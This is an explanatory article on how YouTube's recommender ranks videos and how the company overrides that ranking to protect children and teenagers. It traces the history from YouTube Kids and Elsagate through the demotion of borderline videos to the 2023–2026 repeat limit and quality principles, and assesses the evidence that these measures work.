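# How YouTube overrides its recommendation algorithm to protect children, and whether it works

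## What does YouTube's recommender do by default, and what counts as an override?

YouTube, Google's video-sharing site, holds more than 20 billion videos, according to a 2026 letter it sent to Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. Its recommender system is software that picks and orders the videos offered to a viewer who has not searched for them. Cristos Goodrow, who had spent more than a decade building the system, wrote in a 2021 YouTube blog post that recommendations lead to more viewing than searches or channel subscriptions. Recommendations appear on the homepage, in the Shorts feed (a stream of short vertical videos) and in Up Next, the list beside or below the video now playing. The homepage relies mainly on what the viewer has watched before, and Up Next on the current video, according to YouTube's help page for viewers.

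By default, YouTube's recommender predicts what each viewer will watch and value, and recommends those videos. For children and teenagers, YouTube adds overrides, which are rules or models that change what the ordinary ranking would have shown. The best known is the repeat limit, which reduces how often YouTube recommends teenagers certain categories of video that may be harmful in large amounts. The protection an override gives depends on what the ranking would have shown without it.

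### From billions of videos to a few hundred

Scoring every video each time someone opens the app would take too long, so YouTube narrows the selection first. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a system of two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. The first used a viewer's watch and search history, along with details such as age, region and device, to select a few hundred candidates from millions of videos. The second scored those candidates using much more information, such as how many videos the viewer had already watched from the same channel, and YouTube showed the viewer those with the highest scores.

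The candidate network represented the viewer and each video as lists of numbers, then looked for the videos whose numbers were closest to the viewer's. It had learned from past viewing how to assign these numbers. Goodrow's example is a tennis fan who gets jazz videos because other people who like the same tennis videos also like jazz. By 2019 YouTube was combining candidates from several sources. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) mentions one that matched the topic of the current video and another that counted how often people watched two videos together.

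A language model now selects some of the candidate videos. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, gave every video a short code, with similar videos getting codes that start alike. They then trained a version of Google's Gemini to read a viewer's history (about the last 100 watches in one test) and generate the code of the next video. Each code corresponds to a video in a collection of billions. They trained the model on videos people had clicked on, sampled according to a hand-designed reward for each click.

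For each candidate video, the ranking model then predicts several viewer responses at once. Engagement usually means any measurable use, including likes, but Zhao and colleagues limit it to clicks and watching, and count likes, ratings and dismissals as satisfaction. They also warn that a viewer may click on a video only because the system put it at the top, and that the next model, trained on that click, then treats the system's choice as evidence of the viewer's taste. Their model estimated the effect of position separately to remove it, though they called the general problem an open question.

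### One score from several predictions

A list needs a single order, so the predictions have to become one number. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, give a weighted sum as an example of the usual industry recipe:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is a prediction, and each w is the weight given to that prediction. Suppose YouTube is choosing which of three videos to put at the top of a teenager's homepage. The predictions below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is calculated with a weight of 0.2 for clicks and 0.4 for each of the other two predictions.

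| Video | Click | Watch time | Satisfaction | Score, clicks only | Score, watch time only | Score, all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prank with a misleading thumbnail | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Long feud between two streamers | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Drawing lesson | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.68 |

For the drawing lesson, the sum is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.68. Each choice of weights puts a different video first, although the viewer and the videos stay the same.

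YouTube's real formulas have been more complicated than this. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the weighted predictions together, using weights that engineers tuned by hand. If the weights act as exponents, the logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of the predictions' logarithms, so the table is still a fair guide, although one very low prediction lowers a product more than it lowers a sum.

Wu and colleagues replaced the hand-built formula with a small learned model, which orders videos by

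p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

Here p(click) is the chance that a viewer who looks at the video clicks on it, and p(leave) is the chance that the viewer abandons the list at that point. Lift is the long-run satisfaction YouTube expects after a click, minus what it expects if the viewer leaves without clicking. When there are several objectives, lift is itself a weighted sum, so the formula still depends on weights. In live tests, the first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% over the old formula, and a refinement added 0.66%. When the engineers set the value of leaving to zero, which favored getting the next click, the satisfaction credited to Up Next rose by 0.2% but the total for the platform fell by 0.46%.

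A last step, re-ranking, adjusts the finished order, for instance to keep the list varied.

### From clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube has changed what the weights reward over the years. In its early days, the homepage showed everyone whatever was popular. Personal recommendations then relied on clicks, but Goodrow says YouTube discovered in 2011 that a click did not mean someone had watched the video. He gives the example of a viewer who wants Wimbledon highlights and clicks on one video after another of people talking about the match.

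In 2012 YouTube switched its focus to watch time, changing its suggestions to favour videos that lengthened the whole viewing session. In its August post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube gave two reasons: people who watch more are happier with what they found, and more watching "opens up more opportunities to generate revenue for our partners". According to Goodrow, views immediately fell by 20%, while the time people spent watching rose. Business Insider later reported YouTube's statement that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change. In their 2016 paper, Covington and colleagues describe the ranking target as generally a simple function of the watch time expected each time a video is shown, because ranking by clicks often promoted videos that people opened but did not finish.

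Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people regret some of what they watch. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only when the rating is four or five. Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube uses a model to predict their answers and checks it against real answers kept out of its training. Goodrow, replying to viewers' questions, called satisfaction the most important thing for the recommender "after responsibility" (Tubefilter, 2021). According to YouTube's current help page for creators, the algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction.

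This system is engagement-driven up to a point, but it also uses surveys to discount watch time that people regret. Search Engine Journal reported in 2025, from an interview with a YouTube employee, that clicks and watch time still count. Such behaviour supplies most of the training data because surveys are scarce. He and colleagues tested their language model on live viewers and reported results for engaged users, click-through rate, views and satisfaction. On Shorts, the new candidates raised click-through by 4.96% and satisfaction by 0.39%.

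Viewers may also be satisfied by videos that don't benefit them. A 13-year-old may give five stars to a video about extreme dieting. Goodrow gives the example of a video claiming that the Earth is flat, which YouTube does not want to recommend even if someone is very satisfied by it.

An override sets the prediction aside, so that a video which would have ranked high does not. Adding surveys was not an override, because it only changed what the ordinary ranking rewards. Goodrow wrote that clicks, watch time and surveys "can be overruled" by the company's responsibility to its users and to society. A Google leaflet on how YouTube recommends videos makes a similar distinction, listing "responsibility signals" separately from appeal, engagement and satisfaction. The same technique can serve either purpose. Spacing out similar videos serves the ordinary aim when it keeps a viewer from getting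 bored, but it is an override when YouTube applies it to videos that a teenager would happily have gone on watching.

### Seven ways to change what a child sees

Two of the measures, removal and age restriction, apply before any ranking. YouTube removes videos that break its Community Guidelines, so they can no longer be recommended to anyone. Children can still come across anything the guidelines allow, as well as violations YouTube hasn't detected yet. Age-restricted videos stay up but are available only to signed-in viewers whom YouTube assesses as over 18, according to its letter to Ofcom. A 15-year-old whom YouTube takes for an adult, or who borrows a parent's account, can still watch them.

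Restricting the whole pool is stricter, because YouTube then has to admit a video before a child can see it. YouTube Kids, an app for children up to 12, offers a curated selection. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Katsman and colleagues, 2026) explains how engineers can restrict a recommender to a list of permitted videos. Older systems removed unwanted videos after gathering candidates, or searched only among permitted ones. A language model that recommends videos by generating their codes needs a different method, because every code it generates could be outside the list. At each step, the paper's method gives a probability of zero to any symbol that can't continue a permitted code. If the permitted videos have the codes 1-2-1, 3-1-2 and 3-1-3, a model that has generated 3 can only generate 1 next.

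YouTube has used the method to limit one set of recommendations to 20 million fresh videos, and the restriction took up 0.25% of the model's running time. This use was unrelated to children, but it suggests that computation is no great obstacle to a restricted pool and that the hard part is deciding which videos belong in it. A child limited to the pool can still see videos included by mistake, and the restriction doesn't protect children who use the ordinary site.

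Demotion means recommending a video less often, or not at all, while leaving it on the site. If YouTube multiplied the score of the streamers' feud by 0.4, it would drop from 0.60 to 0.24 and the video would fall below the prank. YouTube has kept some kinds of video out of recommendations since 2011, and its early child safety measures worked this way. Since 2019 it has also demoted "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Human evaluators judge a sample of videos, and YouTube applies a model trained on their judgments to the rest of the site.

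Goodrow reports that this led to a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended to them from channels they didn't subscribe to. He adds that borderline videos now get most of their views by other routes. Demotion doesn't stop children from reaching these videos by routes such as searches, subscriptions and links from friends.

YouTube also promotes sources it considers high-quality on news, health and personal finance, according to its *Recommendations* page. The letter to Ofcom describes separate "quality principles" that guide what YouTube recommends to children and to teenagers. Because screen space is limited, promoting one video pushes another down, but a child who keeps scrolling can still find it.

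Spacing limits how often YouTube recommends videos of one kind, but leaves every video eligible. The repeat limit is an example, and YouTube calls the system behind it a dispersion model. YouTube can still recommend a first video from a limited category to a teenager, but it recommends further ones less often.

Measures that interrupt viewing don't change the recommendations, so they override the viewing more than the ranking. Reminders to take a break or go to bed are on by default. Autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap, is off by default for viewers YouTube knows are under 18. YouTube also has a limit on the Shorts feed. These measures can shorten a session, but a child who dismisses a reminder goes back to the same videos in the same order.

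### Why outsiders find the rules hard to check

YouTube practises self-regulation when it decides which videos to demote and also judges whether it has done so properly. Outsiders have difficulty checking this because an override is the difference between the list of videos a viewer saw and the list the ordinary ranking would have produced, and only YouTube can produce the second list. If a teenager's homepage shows no dieting videos, a rule may have worked, or the teenager may never have shown any interest in them.

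Goodrow argues that publishing a formula would not help much, because there is no fixed one. The system learns every day from more than 80 billion pieces of information and weighs them differently for each viewer. This is a reasonable defence for not publishing how the ranking works, but a weaker one for not publishing the overrides. People at the company decided to demote certain categories or limit them for teenagers, and the company can publish those decisions.

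Outsiders may not know when something has changed. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that creators had documented large drops in viewing after undisclosed changes by YouTube in August 2025. The engineering papers disclose more about method, but they report results as percentage changes in measures such as "satisfaction", which nobody can recompute without YouTube's data.

Official reports provide only part of the missing information. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks they pose, including risks to minors. In its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), Google used a method it had devised to estimate each risk before and after its own safeguards, and concluded that they "address the highest inherent risks". Under the publication plan, Google could remove confidential material before releasing the report. In Britain,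 YouTube has given its risk assessments to Ofcom, so the regulator is better able to question them than a parent or an independent researcher.

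## How did YouTube first change recommendations to protect children?

YouTube's first big protection for children was a separate app, YouTube Kids, released in February 2015. At the time, the main site did not allow accounts for children under 13, but many watched it anyway. YouTube describes the app as a filtered version of the site with a much smaller set of videos. Parents could set a time limit and switch off search.

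At first, software did most of the filtering. Soon after the launch, campaigners complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer and privacy law. They had searched the app and found videos about wine, and its Recommended page then began to offer similar ones. YouTube had limited which videos the app could show, but the app's recommender still learned from searches, so it could promote unsuitable videos that got past the filters.

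### Elsagate

The filter failed publicly in 2017. Thousands of videos on YouTube, some of them in YouTube Kids, showed familiar characters in violent or sexual scenes. In one imitation of Peppa Pig, a dentist painfully pulled out her teeth. People called the affair Elsagate, after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. The producers filled titles and descriptions with phrases such as "learn colors" and "nursery rhymes", which helped the videos pass as children's entertainment. The same words that got the videos recommended also seem to have helped them get past the filter. James Bridle, a British author, wrote that year that such producers built their videos around "algorithmically generated keywords", according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2019).

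In June 2017 YouTube banned videos that put children's characters in inappropriate situations, but this had little effect. After a wave of press reports in November, it closed more than 270 accounts, removed over 150,000 videos, and took advertising off nearly 2 million more. In 2018 it let parents limit the app to channels that people had reviewed.

The purge cleared out much of the old material. In 2021 reporters still found dozens of grotesque cartoons aimed at fans of Minecraft and Among Us on the main site, but not in YouTube Kids. By 2022 most of the app's videos came from partners YouTube had approved in advance, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in ETCentric's *YouTube Kids Finds Right Formula to Improve Video Content*. This was much stricter than the original system, which let in whatever the software failed to catch.

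The app only protects children who use it, though. The Taipei Times reported that people at YouTube privately acknowledged that older children drift from the app to the far larger main site. YouTube had to change the main site's recommendations to protect these children.

### Demoting "borderline" videos

The method came from a campaign against misinformation. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend borderline videos less often, such as those promoting phony miracle cures or making false claims about the 11 September 2001 attacks. The change applied to less than 1% of the videos on the site and began in the United States. YouTube could still recommend these videos to a channel's subscribers.

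YouTube's December 2019 blog post *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* describes the human evaluators and the models used for the demotion. Each rated video received up to nine opinions, doctors advised on medical claims, and the models reviewed hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

The same post is the source of the 70% fall that Goodrow cites in US viewing of borderline videos recommended from channels people did not subscribe to. The fall followed more than 30 changes to the system. According to a footnote, YouTube compared the average for 28 days in September and October 2019 with the level in January, when it first acted. So the reported number is right, but it covers only US viewing that came from these recommendations. YouTube later restated it as a "70% drop in watch time on non-subscribed, recommended content", leaving out the word "borderline". Read literally, that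 would mean Americans spent 70% less time watching everything YouTube recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

The 70% figure covers only watch time from these recommendations, not from subscriptions, searches or links. The post gives neither the total watch time nor the split, so the hours in this example are invented. Suppose Americans had spent 100 hours on borderline videos, 40 of them through these recommendations and 60 through other routes. A 70% fall would cut the 40 hours to 12 and the total to 72, a drop of 28%. The total would fall by less if some viewers then went looking for the videos.

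YouTube also had no comparison group, and watch time may have changed between January and October because of the news or because channels changed what they made. YouTube does not explain how it identified borderline videos for the measurement. If it used the same models that it used to demote them, any video the models missed would have been neither demoted nor counted.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from volunteers about videos they regretted watching, and 71% of those videos had come from recommendations. The volunteers were not a random sample, so this does not refute YouTube's figure. But Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, reported that Mozilla could not confirm YouTube's progress either, because the company did not let outsiders see how the system worked.

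The 70% figure is not specific to children. The December post gives no separate result for young viewers or for the videos of children that YouTube had started demoting in the meantime.

### Videos of children, 2019

The scandal over those videos began in February 2019. Wired found comments by paedophiles under videos with tens of millions of views, and Disney, Nestlé and other companies pulled their advertising, according to KTVU's *YouTube updates policy to ban unaccompanied kids from live-streaming*. YouTube turned off comments on tens of millions of videos featuring minors. Paedophiles had been using the comments to guide one another to videos, but the recommender could also lead them there without any comments.

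Jonas Kaiser, Yaso Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch were studying YouTube's impact in Brazil when they discovered that its system had gathered videos of partially clothed young children and was recommending them to people who had watched similar ones. *On YouTube's Digital Playground* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, recounts the discovery. The New York Times published the finding that June. MIT Technology Review's *YouTube's algorithm makes it easy for pedophiles to find more videos* (2019) describes one case. A Brazilian mother posted a clip of her 10-year-old daughter and another child playing in a backyard pool. Within days it had 400,000 views, largely through recommendations.

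YouTube's recommender can link home videos of children in swimwear without anyone at the company intending it. If some adults watch one such video after another, the system can learn to recommend more of them to anyone who opens one. The harm came from the audience that these recommendations brought to the videos. Most of the videos broke no rule, and YouTube itself described the vast majority of videos of minors as "innocently posted", so removing them would have punished the families.

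The researchers therefore wanted YouTube to stop recommending videos of children altogether. YouTube could already identify such videos automatically, according to the Times article quoted in Streaming Media's *YouTube Highlights Video Policies Meant to Protect Minors*. YouTube refused, saying that recommendations were the biggest source of traffic and that creators relied on those clicks. Tubefilter reported that YouTube attributed 70% of all views to recommendations, a figure unrelated to the 70% fall in borderline viewing. According to MIT Technology Review, the company was also worried about family vloggers, who film their home lives for a living and some of whom have many millions of followers.

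A family channel with the site's average mix of traffic would lose about 70% of its views if recommendations stopped and nothing replaced them. That loss would matter much more to a professional channel than to a parent who posts a pool video for relatives and doesn't need 400,000 strangers to watch it. YouTube could have turned off recommendations for videos of children and let established family channels apply to have them restored. This would have met much of the objection about creators' livelihoods, though the children on those channels would still have been exposed.

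YouTube instead extended its demotion of borderline videos. In *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families*, published on 3 June, the company said it had begun limiting recommendations of videos showing "minors in risky situations" and had already done so for tens of millions of videos. It also barred younger children from live-streaming without an adult clearly present, and updated the model it uses to find videos that may put minors at risk.

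The researchers' proposal required YouTube to judge only whether a video showed a child. The demotion also requires it to judge whether the situation is risky, which is hard when a video shows, for example, a 10-year-old in a backyard pool. The demotion reduces traffic to fewer family channels, but YouTube continues to recommend any risky video that its model wrongly classifies as safe.

How much the change achieved is unknown. When Tubefilter asked what limiting recommendations involved, YouTube declined to comment. Affected videos might have disappeared from Up Next or only moved down the list. The number of videos covered shows that the measure was large, but judging its effect would require knowing how often YouTube still recommended videos of children to the adults who were seeking them out.

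This override protected the children on the screen. It did little about what children themselves were watching.

### "Quality" and the "made for kids" label

A month later, in early July 2019, YouTube changed its recommendations to favour "quality" family videos, without telling their creators. According to the Taipei Times, the company was trying to convince parents that the service was safe and regulators that it was legal. YouTube confirmed the change but declined to give its reasons.

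Traffic changed within days, and one creator posted a chart showing a 98% drop in three days. Nathan Laud, a British animator who makes cartoon songs he describes as educational in aim, lost about 80% of his daily views, mostly views that came from recommendations. When he asked why, YouTube's support staff told him that "everything is working as intended". Views of *Woolly and Tig*, a live-action series about a girl and her stuffed toy, rose by 156% over 30 days. Two of the nursery-rhyme channels that Bridle had criticised lost more than a quarter of their views.

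So the company can redirect small children's viewing very quickly when it chooses to, but it is less clear whether it sent them to better videos. Melissa Hunter, who ran a network of family channels, noticed views surge for another set of mass-produced nursery rhymes, some with Arabic and Korean captions for "learning English". Heather Kirkorian, a professor of early-childhood development, watched some of these and found them harmless but too fast and noisy for toddlers to learn much from. YouTube said the surge was unrelated to its change. The head of Social Blade, which measured the traffic, warned that a channel's views can jump for many reasons.

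In September 2019, YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle FTC allegations that it had collected children's personal data and used it for targeted advertising. Afterwards, creators had to state whether their videos were "made for kids". YouTube turns off comments and personalised advertising on videos with that label, so they earn less. Some creators called the change the "COPPAcalypse", after COPPA, the children's privacy law behind the case.

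The label began as a privacy measure, but it also helped with recommendations. Toddlers usually watch through an adult's account, on a parent's phone or the family television. The label identifies a children's video no matter who is signed in, so YouTube can choose what follows it. But the label costs creators money, which gives them a reason to leave it off. YouTube also classifies some channels as "made for kids" itself.

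Rachel Franz directs a programme on young children at the advocacy group Fairplay. At the Brookings Institution's online panel *Behind the Screen* (2026), she welcomed the privacy protections but argued that they had not changed the incentive to keep children watching. Lower income per view may even favour whoever can make videos most cheaply.

### Defaults and quality principles, 2021

Since 2021, YouTube has interrupted viewing for under-18s by turning autoplay off and reminders on by default. The argument for turning autoplay off is that autoplay removes natural stopping points, which Franz points out young children in particular need in order to disengage. Teenagers can reverse either setting, so the defaults mainly affect those who would not have changed the settings themselves.

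The same year, YouTube turned its preference for quality into a written policy. In 2019 a spokeswoman had said that the company's guidelines for family videos did not determine what it recommended. By October 2021, YouTube was using a set of "quality principles", which it had drawn up with child development specialists, for exactly that purpose. When someone watches a "made for kids" video, the company aims to follow it with something age-appropriate and educational. Its example is a video about how rockets fly, followed by one on how to draw a rocket. (YouTube later wrote separate principles for teenagers.)

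YouTube recommends low-quality videos less, even though they break no rules, and can drop their channels from YouTube Kids. These include videos that are heavily commercial or encourage bad behaviour. YouTube's *Best practices for kids & family content* also lists the "strange use of children's characters", which fairly describes Elsagate, and the repetitive use of keywords that interest children. From November 2021, channels that mostly made low-quality videos could also lose their advertising income. In World Screen's *Keynote*, Lauren Glaubach of YouTube described turning the principles into machine-learning signals and feeding them "deep into our search and discovery systems".

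After YouTube began using its high-quality principles in YouTube Kids recommendations, viewing of videos that reflect those principles rose by more than 45% in the app, according to YouTube's *Enabling a high quality kids experience & helping kids creators thrive*.

The 45% figure is weak evidence that the ranking change worked. If all viewing in the app had grown by 45%, the share going to good videos would have stayed the same. YouTube had also drastically cut the number of channels in the app, which would push viewing towards the remaining ones even without a ranking change. The company decides what counts as high quality, and the figure does not cover the main site.

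Some producers changed what they made. Ryan's World, which began as a channel of toy reviews, moved towards science experiments and skits, and its producer credits the principles for the change. Such changes may matter more than reordering existing videos, because they improve the videos available to recommend.

### How well the filter holds now

But Franz told the Brookings Institution panel that some channels now use AI to make thousands of videos a month, while a traditional animation studio might release a few. Critics call these videos AI slop. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who studies what toddlers watch, showed the panel a nursery rhyme video in which a giant egg rolls out of a barn and a horse with two arms and four legs appears. Another video mixed the alphabet, animals and colours with the Olympics, apparently because the Olympics were trending.

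Some video makers add letters and colours, then put "educational" in the title. Radesky calls these videos pseudo-educational. The Elsagate producers did much the same in 2017, and a model that detects signs of learning could misclassify such videos again.

What small children watched was of poor quality even without AI. A 2025 analysis by Bonus and colleagues, cited in *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers*, found that only a third of the YouTube videos it studied had any educational content, most of it shallow. Three-quarters of the children had watched at least one video with problematic content. These figures include videos that the children or their parents chose, so the recommender is responsible for only part of what the children watched.

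In early 2026 the New York Times watched popular children's channels and then scrolled through the Shorts YouTube recommended. More than 40% of the videos in one 15-minute session appeared to have AI visuals, Futurism reported. In 2025 Kapwing, a video-editing company, opened a new account and found that 104 of the first 500 videos YouTube recommended, or about 21%, were AI-generated, according to the Daily Dot.

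The Times test is closer to a child's experience because the session began with children's channels, whereas the Kapwing account was new and gave YouTube no sign that a child was watching. Both tests were small, and counting AI videos is difficult because adults recognise AI images only about half the time, a figure campaigners cite. AI videos are also not necessarily bad. But YouTube says it aims to follow a children's video with something age-appropriate and educational, and if the Times session was at all typical, it often fails to do so on Shorts.

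YouTube Kids probably has less of a problem with AI videos than the main site. In April 2026, more than 200 organisations and experts asked YouTube to ban AI videos from the app and to stop recommending them to anyone under 18. Gioino (2026), in *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids*, reports that YouTube responded that it limits AI videos in the app to "a small set of high-quality channels" and is developing labels for them. According to the article, the Times found AI videos throughout YouTube Kids, but YouTube replied that none of the 15 channels the newspaper named were in the app. The two percentages don't settle the matter because both come from the main site.

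Franz complained to Gioino that YouTube acts against the channels journalists happen to name. She pointed to the Elsagate purge as proof that YouTube can find such videos in bulk.

YouTube has since taken broader steps. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that by June 2026 the company had closed 16 AI channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing surveys that ask viewers to flag slop. Because toddlers can't fill in surveys, adults would have to answer them for the videos toddlers watch. Creators who don't show their faces in their videos complained that the crackdown was hurting them too.

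In July, YouTube barred channels that upload many repetitive, low-quality videos from earning advertising income, as TechNews in Taiwan reported in *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026). The rule targets the financial incentive to make these videos, but videos that earn nothing can still appear in a child's feed.

Parents can block individual channels in YouTube Kids, but Franz said in July that neither the app nor the main site had a setting to turn off AI videos. YouTube still did not block them in November, according to *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026). Oisin's suggestions for limiting AI videos included spending less time on Shorts.

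## What does the limit on repeated recommendations to teenagers do?

YouTube designed the repeat limit for videos, such as some workout videos, that are fine for a 14-year-old to see once but may do harm when ten similar ones are recommended in a row. Demotion is better suited to videos that YouTube would rather not recommend to anyone. The repeat limit doesn't stop a teenager from searching for more of these videos.

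### Which videos the limit covers

YouTube introduced the limit in the United States in November 2023 for three categories of video: those that compare physical features and idealise some types over others, those that idealise particular fitness levels or body weights, and those that show "social aggression", meaning intimidation and fights without physical contact. YouTube said that one of these might be "innocuous as a single video" but that seeing them repeatedly could be a problem for some teenagers.

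The limit still applied only in the United States the following February, when YouTube promised in its *Safer Internet Day* post to add more countries during 2024. That September, YouTube extended it to teenagers worldwide, with the same three categories. On 3 March 2025, two YouTube directors announced three more categories in *Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube* (Beser and Graham, 2025).

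| Date | Where | Categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | United States | Comparing physical features and idealising some types; idealising certain fitness levels or body weights; intimidation and fights without contact |
| September 2024 | Worldwide | The same three |
| March 2025 | Worldwide | Three added: unrealistic or bad financial advice; delinquency or negative behaviour; teenagers shown as cruel, or encouragement to ridicule others |
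| 2026 letter to Ofcom | No change of area announced | The same six, plus unnamed "more nuanced or mature themes" |

YouTube gave examples of the 2025 additions. Bad financial advice includes telling viewers to buy lottery tickets to get rich. Negative behaviour includes cheating on a test or pretending to work in a shop and offending the customers. Ridicule includes making fun of people for being poor.

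These additions changed what the limit was for. YouTube originally justified the limit by saying that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves when they see repeated messages about ideal standards. That reason applies to videos about perfect bodies but has little to do with lottery tickets or pranks in shops, where the worry is what a teenager might buy or copy. In the 2025 announcement, YouTube quoted Jessica Taylor Piotrowski, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, who gave the broader reason that teenagers "are developing their identity and moral compass". So evidence that repeated body comparisons harm teenagers would support only part of the current list.

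In its letter to Ofcom describing the dispersion model behind the limit, YouTube listed the six categories it had already announced as five, merging the two body categories. It also added "more nuanced or mature themes", saying that watching a lot of them could do harm. YouTube did not name these themes, so a parent can't tell whether videos about loneliness or heartbreak, for example, fall under the limit.

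### The advisory committee

YouTube chose the categories with its Youth and Families Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts in child development, children's media and digital learning. YouTube set up the committee in 2018. It had 12 members when the limit began, according to Tubefilter, and YouTube's *Youth and Families Advisory Committee* page lists 13.

In the 2023 announcement, two members explained the thinking behind the limit. Allison Briscoe-Smith, a clinician and researcher, said that seeing unhealthy ideals more often can emphasise "potentially problematic messages" and affect how some teenagers see themselves. Yalda Uhls, who founded the Center for Scholars & Storytellers, said it was healthy for teenagers to choose what they watch because they are exploring their interests. Together, their views support a limit rather than a ban.

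YouTube describes the committee as independent, though the company assembled it. It says the members helped define the categories, but it has not said whether they also advised on how many videos are too many, or whether they have seen any results. The limit chosen matters at least as much as the categories, because YouTube's published description would be the same whether the limit allowed nine body-comparison videos out of ten or only one.

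### What teenagers can still watch

When the limit began, Engadget's *YouTube's new teen protections limit recommendations on potentially harmful videos* noted that teenagers could still search for the affected videos and that YouTube could still recommend them at least once. YouTube's announcements also describe a change only to recommendations. A 15-year-old who searches for a fitness influencer can still watch that influencer's videos one after another.

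YouTube also changed one part of search at the same time. When someone searches for certain terms about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, a full page interrupts the search with crisis helplines and suggestions for other searches, such as "grounding exercises". The page appears for viewers of all ages, but not for searches about muscle building or get-rich-quick schemes.

YouTube has stricter rules for more dangerous videos. According to its *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and tweens*, a short case study from when the limit covered its first three categories, the Community Guidelines already kept minors from watching some videos about eating disorders, such as personal accounts of behaviour that a viewer could imitate. They also kept minors from watching fights with physical contact, such as someone being beaten up.

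Suppose a video shows two boys shouting in each other's faces in a school corridor. YouTube can recommend it to a teenager, but under the repeat limit it should recommend similar videos less often. If one boy beats up the other, the stricter rule should keep teenagers from seeing the video, however they look for it. The repeat limit therefore applies to the milder videos on a subject, and it works only if YouTube has already caught the worst ones.

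### Quality principles for teenagers

In January 2026 YouTube made a second change to what it recommends to teenagers when it published quality principles for teenage viewers, similar in purpose to those it already had for children's videos. It wrote them with the advisory committee and Uhls's centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. Experts from organisations including the American Psychological Association and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital supported the work.

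YouTube's *Best practices for teen content*, a help page for people who make videos, describes five kinds of high-quality video:

- authentic fun, celebrations and positive relationships
- videos that make teenagers curious about something new
- "deep dive" videos on an interest they already have
- practical skills and common life experiences
- credible, supportive information about mental health

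It also names five low-quality themes: narrow body standards, dangerous or negative behaviour, bullying and hate, obsession with wealth, and aggression. YouTube recommends high-quality videos to teenagers more often and reduces repeated recommendations of low-quality ones. It gives Khan Academy, CrashCourse and TED-Ed as examples of high quality.

The low-quality themes on the help page are broader than the categories in the letter to Ofcom. The letter mentions "unrealistic financial advice targeting teens", while the help page tells creators not to glorify or sensationalise wealth. A tour of a celebrity's sports cars contains no financial advice, but it could glorify wealth. The help page also advises against depicting dangerous or unethical behaviour even when a video shows the possible consequences, so a cautionary story could count as low quality. If YouTube applies the repeat limit to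 everything on the help page, the limit covers far more videos than the letter's six categories suggest.

The principles also show that YouTube considers some repetition good, such as recommending more astronomy videos to a teenager who likes astronomy. An interest such as weightlifting is harder to handle, because a detailed lesson on technique deepens the hobby, while repeated images of perfect physiques promote a narrow body standard. Many videos do both, so YouTube's system has to choose between one policy that favors recommending more of them and another that favors recommending fewer.

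### What such a system has to do

YouTube has not explained how the dispersion model works. It has not published the threshold at which a video counts as belonging to a category, the number of such videos it allows, the time window over which it counts them or the model's error rates. It also has not said whether it counts Shorts and Up Next together. But to enforce any limit of this kind, YouTube has to classify videos, identify teenage viewers, count what those viewers have recently seen and reorder the recommendations.

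People can't check every video on YouTube, so a model has to estimate how likely each one is to belong to a limited category, and YouTube has to choose how high that estimate must be before the limit applies. The categories make this hard. Software can recognise a gym fairly easily, but whether a video "idealises" something depends on its message. In its *Safer Internet Day* post, YouTube described the aggression category as "real-world", so the model may also have to tell a real confrontation from a scene in a drama.

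In an invented example, 100 of the 1,000 videos that YouTube might recommend to teenagers belong to a limited category. The model flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, which is only 5% of the harmless videos but 36% of all the videos it flags. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the missing 20 but would also flag more harmless videos.

A wrong flag does less harm under a repeat limit than under a ban, because a teenager can still come across the video once or search for it. This is a good argument for setting the threshold for flagging low. Wrong flags can harm creators more than teenagers, since someone who teaches weight training might have most of a channel's videos flagged and lose many teenage viewers. Under the DSA, Google assesses the risk of restricting too much of what minors can watch, as well as the risk of exposing them to unsuitable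 videos.

**Identifying the viewer.** To apply the limit, YouTube has to know that a teenager is watching. It relies on the age a user gives and on age inference. The limit also covers some younger viewers. A later edition of the case study, YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*, describes the limit as an additional layer of protection for teens and pre-teens.

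The system needs a record of each viewer's recent exposure to the videos the limit covers, and YouTube has to decide what counts as exposure. It could count every such video that appeared on the screen, only those the teenager opened, or only those the teenager watched for some time. Counting appearances would be strictest, since a teenager who scrolled past one dieting video would already be less likely to get another.

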